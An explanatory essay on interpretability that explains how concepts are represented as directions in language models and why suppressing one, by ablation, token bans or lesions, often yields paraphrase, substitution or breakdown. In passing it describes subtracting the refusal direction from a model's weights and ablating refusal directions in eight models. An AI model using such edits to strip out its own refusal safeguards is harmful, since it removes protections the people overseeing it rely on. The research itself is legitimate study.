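# Why suppressing a concept in a language model produces paraphrase rather than silence

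## How a concept is represented in a language model and how it is suppressed

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Software draws one piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. In computing the probabilities, the model produces long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what these numbers do, have found that some patterns in them correspond to particular meanings, such as a city, an emotion or the harmfulness of a request. They can also block such a pattern while the model runs. The model still produces text, but it may change the subject or break down into nonsense. It may also convey the blocked meaning in different words, which raises the question of where that meaning came from.

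A concept here is a meaning that the model can use and express in many wordings, rather than any one word for it. Suppression is any intervention meant to keep the model from using or expressing a concept, whether or not it removes the concept.

Suppose a model completes the sentence "At night the keeper climbed the stairs of the" with "lighthouse". Researchers locate the internal signal for lighthouses, remove it and run the model again. Now it writes "tower that warns ships". This example is invented, as are the numbers attached to it below.

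### From tokens to word scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer, the standard design, as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers taken from a table. Every layer adds more vectors to it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. In Gaperon, the model used in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), that total is 4,096 numbers long and passes through 32 layers.

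Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the current position, which is how information moves along a sentence. An MLP layer works at a single position. Its first matrix compares the vector there with a large set of stored patterns, and its second matrix adds an associated vector for each pattern that matches. Many researchers therefore treat the MLP layer as a store of keys and values, a view that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) summarises, and look there for the model's facts.

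*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. An edit to the stream at one position therefore reaches every later component that reads that position. But attention heads also read earlier positions, so a suppressed concept can return if its signal survives at one of them.

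After the last layer, the model uses the unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by multiplying the final residual-stream vector with that token's vector, number by number, and summing the products (the dot product, written h·w). The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each score is also a sum, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split it into the contributions of each head and MLP layer. Multiplying any other vector in the stream with the unembedding in the same way gives that vector's footprint, the vocabulary items whose scores it raises or lowers at the output.

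### A concept as a direction

A direction is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) in the residual stream. When a concept is present in a text, the activations, which are the stream's values on that text, shift along the concept's direction. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples refute the strong form. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, for instance, and one study of two models found directions for relations common in text, such as country and capital, but none for rare ones, such as company and chief executive.

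The weak form also doesn't guarantee that because one concept has a direction in one model, another concept or another model will have one too, so anyone looking for a lighthouse direction has to show that it exists. The result can also depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were only 62 to 75% accurate at distinguishing "black" from "white", but 99% accurate at distinguishing "mine" from "yours".

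To find a concept's direction, researchers usually run the model on texts that involve the concept and texts that do not, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and subtract the average for the second set from the average for the first. For example, suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 4.5) on texts that involve lighthouses and (1, 0.5) on the others. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

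The direction u depends on the texts used to estimate it. If most of the lighthouse texts are set by the sea and most of the others are not, u will point partly towards the sea. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has a direction, an estimate from limited contrasting data may include other things that occur with the concept. The estimate can be stable. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82 (1 means identical), compared with 0.29 for a direction fitted by regression. But a stable estimate may still be contaminated, because both halves may share the same bias.

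Models seem to represent more concepts than their streams have dimensions, which is possible only if the concepts' directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled texts. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises the rebuilding error and the total activity, so most entries stay at zero on any given token. A feature is one of these dictionary directions together with its level of activity. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found that a concept such as China corresponded to a group of features spread over several layers. When they set that group to zero, the model's answer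 to a question about China's capital changed from "Beijing", at 97%, to other capitals, with "Madrid" first at 39%.

Features also have weaknesses as targets for suppression. Automatic descriptions of them can mislead. Deng and colleagues found no mention of Spain in the descriptions of the features they had extracted from prompts about Spain. The activation rebuilt from features also leaves out part of the original. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites growing evidence that sparse autoencoders often do worse than simple linear methods.

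*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) also reports internal representations of emotion concepts in a large commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Experiments on the same model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggest that a concept's vector contains much more than a tendency to say the concept's name. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the resulting vector in two. One part was a combination of directions that each make a particular token more likely, now or later; the other was the remainder. The token-related part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. Yet when the researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped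 its choice for another along that part alone, the new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. An edit could thus change what a model names while leaving most of the concept's vector in place, although the experiment does not establish how much meaning the remainder carries.

### Taking the direction out

Directional ablation subtracts from an activation h its component along u:

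h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how far h extends along u. Subtracting (h·u)u reduces that component to zero and leaves the part of h perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation after "climbed the stairs of the" is h = (2, 6). Then h·u = 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6, and h' = (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2). The result has no component along u, since h'·u = −0.96 + 0.96 = 0.

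Now give this toy model a vocabulary of three words and let h be its final vector.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | (0.6, 0.8) | 6.0 | 0.0 | 64% | 9% |
| beacon | (0, 0.9) | 5.4 | 1.1 | 35% | 26% |
| tower | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1% | 65% |

"Tower" now ranks first because the edit lowered the scores for "lighthouse" and "beacon", which both lie in the footprint of u, and left the score for "tower" unchanged. This requires no mechanism that detects the edit or compensates for it. A real model would be less simple, since an edit in a middle layer passes through many further layers before it affects the score of any word.

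Those further layers can also write along u again, so the standard procedure, which *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) sets out in full, repeats the subtraction at every layer and token position. As a control, *From Behavior to Mechanism* compared removing its fitted direction with removing a random one. Removing the random direction changed the text of 42 out of 50 completions in one test and 44 out of 50 in the other, but preserved the behaviour under study. Removing the fitted direction eliminated most of that behaviour. Different wording after an ablation is therefore weak evidence by itself, because almost any disturbance will change the wording.

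Setting the component along u to zero is also questionable. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that the formula treats zero as "concept absent", whereas ordinary activations may lie well away from zero. In the toy model, texts without lighthouses average 1 along u, so a component of 0 is lower than is typical of them. The correction adds this average back, giving h' + 1 × u = (−1, 2). In one model of a different design, a recurrent network, plain directional ablation produced strings of nonsense, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Some breakdowns after suppression may therefore come mostly from the replacement value rather than the loss of the concept.

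### Word, direction, component, weights

Directional ablation changes a model's activations. To keep lighthouses out of the output, an engineer could instead ban the word, disable a component that handles the concept, or change the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training.

A word ban acts at the last step of generation, when the software sets the scores of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity before each draw. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods on 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using a list of related words. Google's Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words and their derivatives in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention them. Instructing the model to avoid them raised this to 91%, and banning their tokens raised it to 98.5%. The ban was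 crude. One card's forbidden phrase contained the Italian for "for" and "the", so the ban blocked 2,171 tokens. Human readers still guessed the target from 38% of the descriptions written under token constraints, compared with 23% of those written under instruction.

In the same study, the researchers also tried to suppress the concepts behind the forbidden words. They picked the most active autoencoder feature for each word and pushed the residual stream away from the average of those features at one layer. Only about 56% of the descriptions complied, and readers guessed 31% of the targets. The low compliance may only mean that the edit missed much of each concept, since it used one feature per word at a single layer. The token ban is a better comparison for the lighthouse case because it forbids the word but leaves the model's internals intact, so a paraphrase like "the tower that warns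 ships" would be expected.

Disabling a component, such as an attention head, means replacing its output with something else, because a transformer has no null value. Zero ablation writes zeros. Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation writes the component's output on some other input. Zero is simple but arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and it can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the other two methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, if every input mentions a lighthouse, these methods preserve the information that a lighthouse was mentioned.

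The choice of replacement values can determine the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components thought responsible for a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Using zeros inflated the survival rate because it also removed components that had been suppressing the predicted word.

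Edits to the weights persist after the run ends. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) makes a coarse edit, setting blocks of weights to zero to imitate brain damage. A directional edit can also be made to the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) subtracts the direction linked to refusing requests from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, so no component can add anything along it. This is mathematically equivalent to subtracting the direction during the run, so a permanent edit of this type removes no more of a concept than a temporary one.

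The ban guarantees only that certain tokens are absent, and directional ablation guarantees only that the component along u is zero. Theorems about erasure extend the second guarantee to classes of simple classifiers. None of these guarantees establishes what happened to the concept, and the phrase "the tower that warns ships" is consistent with at least four explanations.

The edit may have removed the concept, leaving the model to build the phrase from the separate concepts of keepers, stairs, towers and ships. In that case, the model would fail if someone asked which lens such a tower uses. Alternatively, the direction u may have captured the word "lighthouse" and its near synonyms but little of their meaning. The model may also have represented the concept twice, with the second copy in another direction or at an earlier token such as "keeper", and the edit may have removed only one copy.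 Finally, the edit may have removed the signal, and later layers may have rebuilt it from the rest of the sentence.

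## Paraphrase, substitution, breakdown and loss: what models do when a concept is suppressed

When suppression keeps a model from writing "lighthouse", the model may instead produce a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning in other words; a substitution, which is fluent but means something else; or a breakdown, which is garbled or repetitive. Loss is a property of the model rather than of a text, and means that no prompt can get the model to express the concept any more. A model that has lost a concept still writes something, so a researcher cannot recognise loss from a single output.

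### Tests for the four outcomes

To test for paraphrase, researchers can show the prompt and the model's continuation to readers who don't know which concept was suppressed, and ask what the text refers to. If the continuation is a paraphrase, these readers should name the concept more often than readers who see only the prompt. In the invented example, suppose the prompt "At night the keeper climbed the stairs of the" is enough for 40% of readers to guess "lighthouse". If 90% guess it when the model adds "tower that warns ships", the added words have conveyed the meaning. If the model adds only "tower" and the figure stays at 40%, that word has conveyed nothing new about lighthouses, and readers are guessing from the keeper and the stairs.

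In a substitution, readers find the text fluent and mostly agree that it means something else. In a breakdown, they can't agree on any meaning, or the text keeps repeating the same few words. Software can count repeated words, but unedited models sometimes repeat themselves too, so the count must be compared with the unedited model's count on the same prompts. A random edit of similar size is also a useful control.

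Showing that a model has lost the concept of a lighthouse requires many prompts. With the edit in place, researchers would ask the model what guides ships past rocks at night, which buildings use a Fresnel lens, and what the Italian word "faro" means. They would also ask multiple-choice questions, on which a model without the concept should do no better than chance. The prompts must not explain what a lighthouse is, or the model could answer from the explanation. The model must also still answer comparable questions about, say, windmills, because a model that can no longer answer anything will fail the lighthouse questions too. Even then, the researchers have shown only that none of their prompts drew out the concept, and another prompt might.

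| Outcome | What the model writes after "the stairs of the" | What readers take it to mean | Answers to questions about lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "tower that warns ships" | a lighthouse | some correct, perhaps not all |
| Substitution | "castle and locked the gate" | a castle | correct or incorrect |
| Breakdown | "stairs of the stairs of the stairs" | nothing definite | often unreadable |
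| Loss | "building", for example | a building | no better than chance, while answers about windmills stay correct |

The rows for paraphrase and loss exclude each other, because a model that writes "tower that warns ships" has expressed the meaning in response to a prompt. It may still have lost part of the concept, such as the facts about lenses. Substitution can occur whether or not the concept is lost. A model that writes "castle" may still know everything it knew about lighthouses and answer every later question about them correctly.

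### The rabbit that became a habit

A well-known rhyming experiment produced a substitution that is easy to mistake for a paraphrase. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model had candidate rhymes before it began the second. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at that point, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

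The new line drops the rabbit, which is the concept the researchers suppressed, though it resembles the old line in attributing the grabbing to hunger and rhyming with "grab it". Nothing in the new line suggests a rabbit, and the only hint of one in the couplet is the carrot, which was in the prompt. A paraphrase would have kept the animal in some form, perhaps as a creature with long ears. Whether an output counts as a paraphrase therefore depends on which concept the researchers suppressed, not only on how closely the output resembles the original sentence.

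A paraphrase was also unlikely because the line had to rhyme with "grab it", and few descriptions of a rabbit do. "Habit" fitted and was already active. The experiment is good evidence that the model plans its rhymes, but it doesn't show what the model would have written about rabbits in ordinary prose.

The switch from "Beijing" to "Madrid" in the China experiment by Deng and colleagues was also a substitution. The new answer is still a capital city, but nobody could infer China from it.

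### A ban on one tool call

Banning a particular string can leave the meaning almost untouched, unlike substitution, which replaces it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gives an example from small language models used as agents, which act by writing commands (tool calls) that other software executes. If a call fails, the software usually adds the call and an error message to the agent's context so that the model can correct itself. In the six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, adding these made the model more likely to repeat the failed call. When the models chose among four fixed calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

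One remedy Gumaan tried was a ban that made exact repeats impossible. The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 24 tasks in a simulated office. In one task the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It did the conversion, then wrote a faulty call to save the number 54.6806 in a file called "conversion.md". Without the ban, it wrote this call five times in a row, character for character. With the ban, it wrote the call once. Its next four calls used the same tool, file and number but added an argument made of fragments of the error message, and they failed too.

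A reader can see that the altered calls attempt the same action, so they pass the test for paraphrase. The model keeps attempting the action because this ban, like the word ban in the Taboo study, changes nothing that led to the call. The task, the tool descriptions and the earlier steps are all still in the context. Gumaan also ran the ban after replacing the failed call in the context with a short description of the failure. On the same task, the model again wrote the call, this time with text-replacement commands attached to the number. It no longer had a copy to imitate, so it had evidently worked out the call again from the rest of the context.

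The new calls were so close to the old one partly because the ban blocks only the last token of a failed call. Blocking the first token would also rule out correct calls to the same tool. A model repeating a failed call has therefore written nearly all of it before the ban takes effect, and can change only the ending. A ban on the single word "lighthouse" would give a model more freedom.

It is unclear how often this happened. Gumaan chose the example because it had the most exact repeats of any task, so it is an extreme case. Across all 24 tasks, the ban reduced exact repeats from 31% to 8% of failed actions, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%. A count of repeats that ignored the order of arguments fell by the same amount, so Gumaan concludes that the model was writing different calls. But a call with an added argument is different under both counts, so neither would have caught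 the evasion in the example. Elsewhere in the paper, Gumaan writes that near-identical calls occur "sometimes", but gives no figure.

### Circumlocution in people and damaged models

People who lose access to a word often paraphrase it. Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, and one of its most common symptoms is anomia, a difficulty in finding words. A person with anomia who sees a picture of a watch may be unable to name it but still describe it as the thing on your wrist that tells the time, which clinicians call circumlocution. The same person may also pick the right name from a list, or produce it after hearing its first sound. These signs indicate that the person still has the concept but has difficulty retrieving the word. They serve the same purpose as the follow-up questions in the test for loss.

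Anomia doesn't always lead to circumlocution. One speaker quoted in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, retelling Cinderella, says that the prince found "the thing", a placeholder that doesn't describe the slipper at all. A listener knows what it refers to only because the speaker had just named the slipper.

If damage to a language model has effects like those of aphasia, its output should contain circumlocution. *Artificial Aphasias* looked for a wide range of aphasia symptoms, including this one. The researchers damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, by zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They did this for 2,528 combinations of model, layer, matrix and severity, and collected 112,426 outputs. For comparison, they took 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, an archive of transcribed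 speech, 5,000 from people with aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text for the symptoms in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025), a test adapted from clinical practice. The symptom profiles of people and models differed widely.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Outputs of damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Anomia | 22.2% | 0.3% |
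| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic text | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Repetition is a form of breakdown, and off-topic text is often a substitution. In one published example, a damaged model asked to describe a scene wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. Another, asked which object is used for cutting, produced the non-word "kneec". A third wrote that the girl "has a thing" and the boy "has a thing", which resembles the Cinderella speaker's placeholder, but such outputs were rare.

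The 0.3% figure for anomia doesn't measure how often the models paraphrased. The test has no separate item for circumlocution, and a fluent description without any visible search for words might not count as a symptom. Most of the prompts also make circumlocution hard to detect. When a model is asked to describe the best trip it ever took, for example, researchers can't tell which word the damage kept it from using. Picture naming would be a better test because the researcher knows the target word.

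The high rate of repetition is also weaker evidence about damage than it seems. On prompts that ask for connected text, the researchers found that repetition, stock phrases and off-topic text had an average rate of 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. Much of the repetition therefore comes from how these small models generate text when the software always picks the most likely token. The scoring is also uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Roll and colleagues found that human experts reached only 0.29 with one another, and the automatic scorer reached 0.26 against the experts' majority verdict.

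A model's text can also break down while its activations still carry information about the input. *Artificial Aphasias* trained simple linear classifiers to read properties of the input from the models' activations, and the classifiers' performance changed by less than 2% after the models were damaged. The classifiers were coarse, so this doesn't show that every concept survived.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, see a closer resemblance between models and patients. They trained two models on the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, which is halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, which is fluent but makes little sense. They then disabled the components most involved in learning each type, which caused a more systematic and more aphasia-like decline than random damage of the same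 size. This need not contradict *Artificial Aphasias*, which also found that some kinds of damage resembled some types of aphasia more than others. But Wang and colleagues measured the decline with a clinical score that combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a lower score doesn't show whether the model described the object it failed to name, named a different one or wrote nonsense.

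### Removing an "aphasia direction"

The studies above damaged weights or components and did not target a concept. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to concept suppression because it includes directional ablation. The researchers first switched off attention heads in 11 models to produce output that a classifier trained on AphasiaBank transcripts would label as aphasic. The models had to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The method succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 heads switched off, for example, Llama-2-13B-chat produced only "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me" when retelling Cinderella, but it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story. One "yes" is weak evidence that the model knew the story, but its failure to tell the story does not establish that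 the knowledge was lost.

The researchers also used transcripts of patients and healthy speakers to compute a direction for each type of aphasia, much as one would for lighthouses. When they added a direction to intact models, at least one of two experts recognised the targeted type in 58% of the outputs they judged. They then removed the direction from the damaged models to see whether this would restore normal speech. In 53 of 54 cases the classifier no longer found the targeted type, but 52 of those 53 outputs were scrambled text.

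This result does not show that removing a direction usually causes breakdown. The models had already lost some of their attention heads, and removing a random direction instead of the aphasia direction also eliminated the targeted type in 50 or 51 of the 54 cases, so it seems that almost any further disturbance was enough to make them break down. The aphasia direction also represented a manner of speaking rather than a subject such as lighthouses, so the models had no suppressed meaning to express in other words.

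Yang and colleagues (2026) tested picture naming in models that accept both images and text. According to the summary in *Language Impairment as a Lens*, disturbing early layers stopped the models from answering, disturbing middle layers led to words with a related but wrong meaning (substitution), and disturbing late layers led to invented words (closer to breakdown). The summary does not mention circumlocution, although picture naming would have been a good way to look for it.

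### How common is paraphrase?

None of these studies reports how often models paraphrase. The rhyme and China experiments produced substitutions, while the lesion studies mostly recorded repetition, irrelevant text and scrambled sentences. Researchers have documented the near-identical tool calls for only one task. In experiments on copying, models also paraphrased after an internal edit, rewording a passage they would otherwise have repeated. Paraphrase does occur, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the usual outcome.

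The closest thing to a count of paraphrases is the share of Taboo cards that readers still guessed after Candussio and colleagues suppressed the concepts behind the forbidden words. But the target was not among the suppressed concepts. If the target was "lighthouse" and the forbidden words included "sea" and "ship", a correct guess of "lighthouse" would not show whether the description conveyed the idea of the sea in other words. Measuring paraphrase would have required readers to guess the forbidden words.

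Common ways of scoring suppression can also hide paraphrase. A program that searches the output for "lighthouse" will count "tower that warns ships", "castle" and a string of repeated articles as equally successful. Measuring how far the probability of "lighthouse" has fallen doesn't distinguish them either. To count paraphrases, a study would need readers who guess the suppressed concept from the output without being told what it is, a comparison with guesses made from the prompt alone, and prompts that leave the model room to describe the concept.

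## Why a language model cannot simply fall silent

The simplest explanation of paraphrase is that the softmax's token probabilities always add up to 1. When an edit lowers the probability of one word, the other tokens together gain exactly what it lost, and the software still draws a token. The most likely alternatives are often words of related meaning. This explanation doesn't require a second copy of the concept or repair by later layers.

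### What one word loses, the others gain

Suppose a story about a quarrel has reached the words "By now her father was", and the model has only four candidates for the next word: "angry" with a probability of 0.60, "furious" with 0.20, "shouting" with 0.12 and "calm" with 0.08. If the software bans "angry", the remaining probabilities add up to 0.40. The software then divides each by 0.40 so that they add up to 1 again, which gives "furious" 0.50, "shouting" 0.30 and "calm" 0.20.

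The ban raises the probability of "calm" and "furious" by the same factor, regardless of their meaning. But the story so far had already made words for anger likely, and the ban doesn't change the story, so those words still have 80% of the probability after the ban, down from 92%.

An edit inside the model usually changes the scores of several words at once. Subtracting 4 from a word's score divides its probability by about 55, and subtracting 3 divides it by about 20, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The table compares the ban with two such edits.

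| Word | No edit | Ban on "angry" | "Angry" down by 4, "furious" by 3 | The same, with "shouting" also down by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| furious | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| shouting | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| calm | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The first edit nearly eliminates "angry" and "furious", but "shouting" now ranks first, so the father is still angry. If the software draws a word at random instead of taking the top one, it will pick "calm" about one time in three. The second edit also lowers "shouting", so "calm" ranks first, which is a substitution rather than a paraphrase. The outcome therefore depends on whether the edit misses some wording that fits the context. It probably will, because a phrase such as "red in the face" expresses anger in words that are rarely about anger in other contexts.

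Unedited models show the same competition between wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, so each takes probability from the other, and the score of one word understates the probability the model gives the answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) makes this precise by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of a concept, which for "whirlpool bath" might include "bath" and "bathtub". Suppressing one word removes its term from the sum and increases the others.

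Evidence that suppression has this effect in real models comes from unlearning, in which engineers train a model further to make it forget something. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to stop giving certain answers about fictional authors. One answer was that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Training cut the probability of that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but when the researchers asked the question again, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

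To see where the probability had gone, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood. Another language model rated the most likely fifth as closest in meaning to the answers targeted for removal. Early in training, these close alternatives became more probable as the target answers became less probable. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect and attribute it to the softmax. The softmax explanation predicts this rise, but the rise doesn't prove it. In the quarrel example, the scores of the untouched words stay fixed, whereas training changes the model's weights and so may also have raised the scores of the paraphrases directly.

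Li and colleagues also trained models to avoid both the target answers and the alternatives the models were most likely to give. According to the judge, the new answers were more fluent and less like the originals than those from earlier methods. This fits the idea that paraphrases remain because suppression doesn't target them, regardless of how their probability rises.

### Ablation after the last layer changes word scores

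Dang and Ngo (2026) prove in *Centered Ablation* that directional ablation after the last layer is equivalent to lowering the scores of chosen words, although it changes a vector in the residual stream rather than changing the scores directly.

Let h be the residual stream at that point, d the number of entries in it, and |h| its length. Only two operations remain. The first is a normalisation, which the earlier examples left out. It divides h by the typical size of its entries, |h|/√d, and multiplies each entry by a fixed number called the gain. The second is the unembedding, which turns the result into word scores. The proof has four steps.

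1. Ablation with strength s replaces h with h − s(h·u)u. A strength of 1 is the plain ablation described earlier, while a strength of 3 overshoots, leaving a component twice as large as the original and opposite in sign.
2. The gain and the unembedding are both linear, so they can act on h and u separately. Acting on u, they give one number for each token in the vocabulary. This list of numbers, f, is the footprint of u, and the edit subtracts s(h·u) times f.
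3. The dot product h·u equals |h| times the cosine of the angle between h and u. Dividing by |h|/√d, as the normalisation does, cancels the length. The edit therefore subtracts s√d cos(h,u) times f from the word scores.
4. Ablation also changes the length of the vector, so the normalisation divides by a slightly different number. This multiplies every score by the same positive factor, τ, and leaves their order unchanged.

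Put together:

new scores = τ × [old scores − s√d cos(h,u) f]

The footprint depends only on u and the model's weights, so it is the same at every step of every text. The cosine, which depends on the context, determines how strongly the edit acts. τ makes no difference if the software always takes the top-ranked token, but it makes random draws somewhat more or less varied.

For example, a stream of 4,096 numbers has √d = 64, so at a strength of 1 and a cosine of 0.25, the multiplier is 16. If the footprint is 0.25 for "angry", 0.1875 for "furious" and 0 for the other two words, the first two scores fall by 4 and 3, as in the table. Tripling the strength lowers them by 12 and 9. That all but eliminates both words but, ignoring τ, leaves "shouting" with a probability of 0.60 and "calm" with 0.40. Increasing the strength further lowers the scores of words in the footprint, but it can't add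 words to the footprint.

Dang and Ngo tested the formula on eight models by ablating directions linked to refusing requests. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's answer for 96.1% of prompts, using only the unedited activations. It was right for more than 96% of prompts in seven models and 82% in the eighth, Google's Gemma-2-9B.

The formula doesn't hold at earlier layers because attention heads and MLP layers still process the edited vector, and they do so nonlinearly. The edited vector may no longer match a pattern in an MLP layer that the original matched, and it may match new ones. Attention heads at later positions also take the edited vector as input. The effect on word scores therefore depends on the whole text, so no fixed list of numbers describes it.

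An edit after the last layer affects later computation only through the words the software chooses, so the model's internal processing of the quarrel continues as before. Any anger that survives such an edit is therefore not evidence of redundancy or self-repair. Standard directional ablation subtracts the direction at every layer, and the formula covers only the last of those subtractions.

### Removing an emotion's words from a story

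Dang and Ngo also tried to remove emotions from stories. They computed directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear in the same eight models by contrasting 120 short stories for each emotion with those for the other three. The stories implied the emotions without naming them, but most of the footprints still consisted of words for those emotions. The happiness directions mainly affected words such as "joyful" and "delighted", the sadness directions "melancholy" and "loneliness", and the fear directions "panic" and "alarm". Some sadness footprints also contained "worn" and "faded", which suggest sadness only in certain contexts.

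Three of the models were then instructed to write stories on 40 new topics and make the main character feel a given emotion. While they wrote, the researchers ablated that emotion's direction after the last layer. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, read each story without seeing the instruction and chose the character's strongest emotion from a list of twelve, or "neutral". This is close to the paraphrase test described earlier, but with a model instead of human readers.

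The researchers compared the standard direction with a corrected one. After the last layer, the vectors for all kinds of text point in roughly the same direction because they share a large component. If a concept's direction overlaps with this component, its cosine with ordinary text is not zero, and the ablation alters text unrelated to the concept. Centred ablation, the method that gives the paper its title, first removes the shared component from the concept's direction. The correction by Marshall and colleagues addresses the same problem by keeping the direction and changing the value that counts as "concept absent".

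The table gives the average changes for happiness, sadness and fear across the three models.

| Strength | Emotion words, standard direction | Stories judged to convey the emotion, standard | Emotion words, centred direction | Stories judged to convey the emotion, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −1.1 points | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −26% | −10.6 points | −43% | −10.8 points |
| 3 | +470% | −21.4 points | −60% | −19.2 points |

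At triple strength, the centred edit removed 60% of the emotion's words, while the share of stories in which the judge recognised the emotion fell by 19 percentage points. Without any edit, the judge recognised the emotion in 57 to 93% of stories, depending on the emotion, so the edit made roughly a fifth to a third of those stories unrecognisable to the judge. This is still a much smaller proportional drop than the drop in words.

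The experiment has several weaknesses. The judge identified the right emotion in only 65.6% of 160 labelled stories, and it tended to confuse happiness with pride and fear with nervousness. Some of the stories it judged to have lost the emotion may therefore have conveyed something close to it. At triple strength, the centred edit also substantially changed 53 to 62% of answers to unrelated requests, so it disturbed much more than the emotion. Finally, the emotion may have survived because the plot conveyed it, since a story about a funeral can be sad without the word "melancholy". In that case, the models kept the meaning without having to find new words for it.

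The results for anger are better evidence of a change in expression. In all eight models, the footprint of the anger direction was mainly closing quotation marks after question marks, exclamation marks and other punctuation, because angry characters in the stories tended to shout. When the researchers ablated the direction, the models wrote less dialogue and expressed the anger in narration instead. Even with ablation at triple strength, the share of stories that the judge considered angry barely changed, falling from 90% to 88% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 90% to 85% in Gemma-2-9B, and staying at 75% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the frequency of words for anger rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per 100 words.

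Here the model paraphrased a whole scene. The researchers had found the direction by contrasting angry stories with other stories, and it mostly affected how the characters spoke. The edit therefore made shouting in quotation marks less likely, but the model could still write a sentence like "her father was furious."

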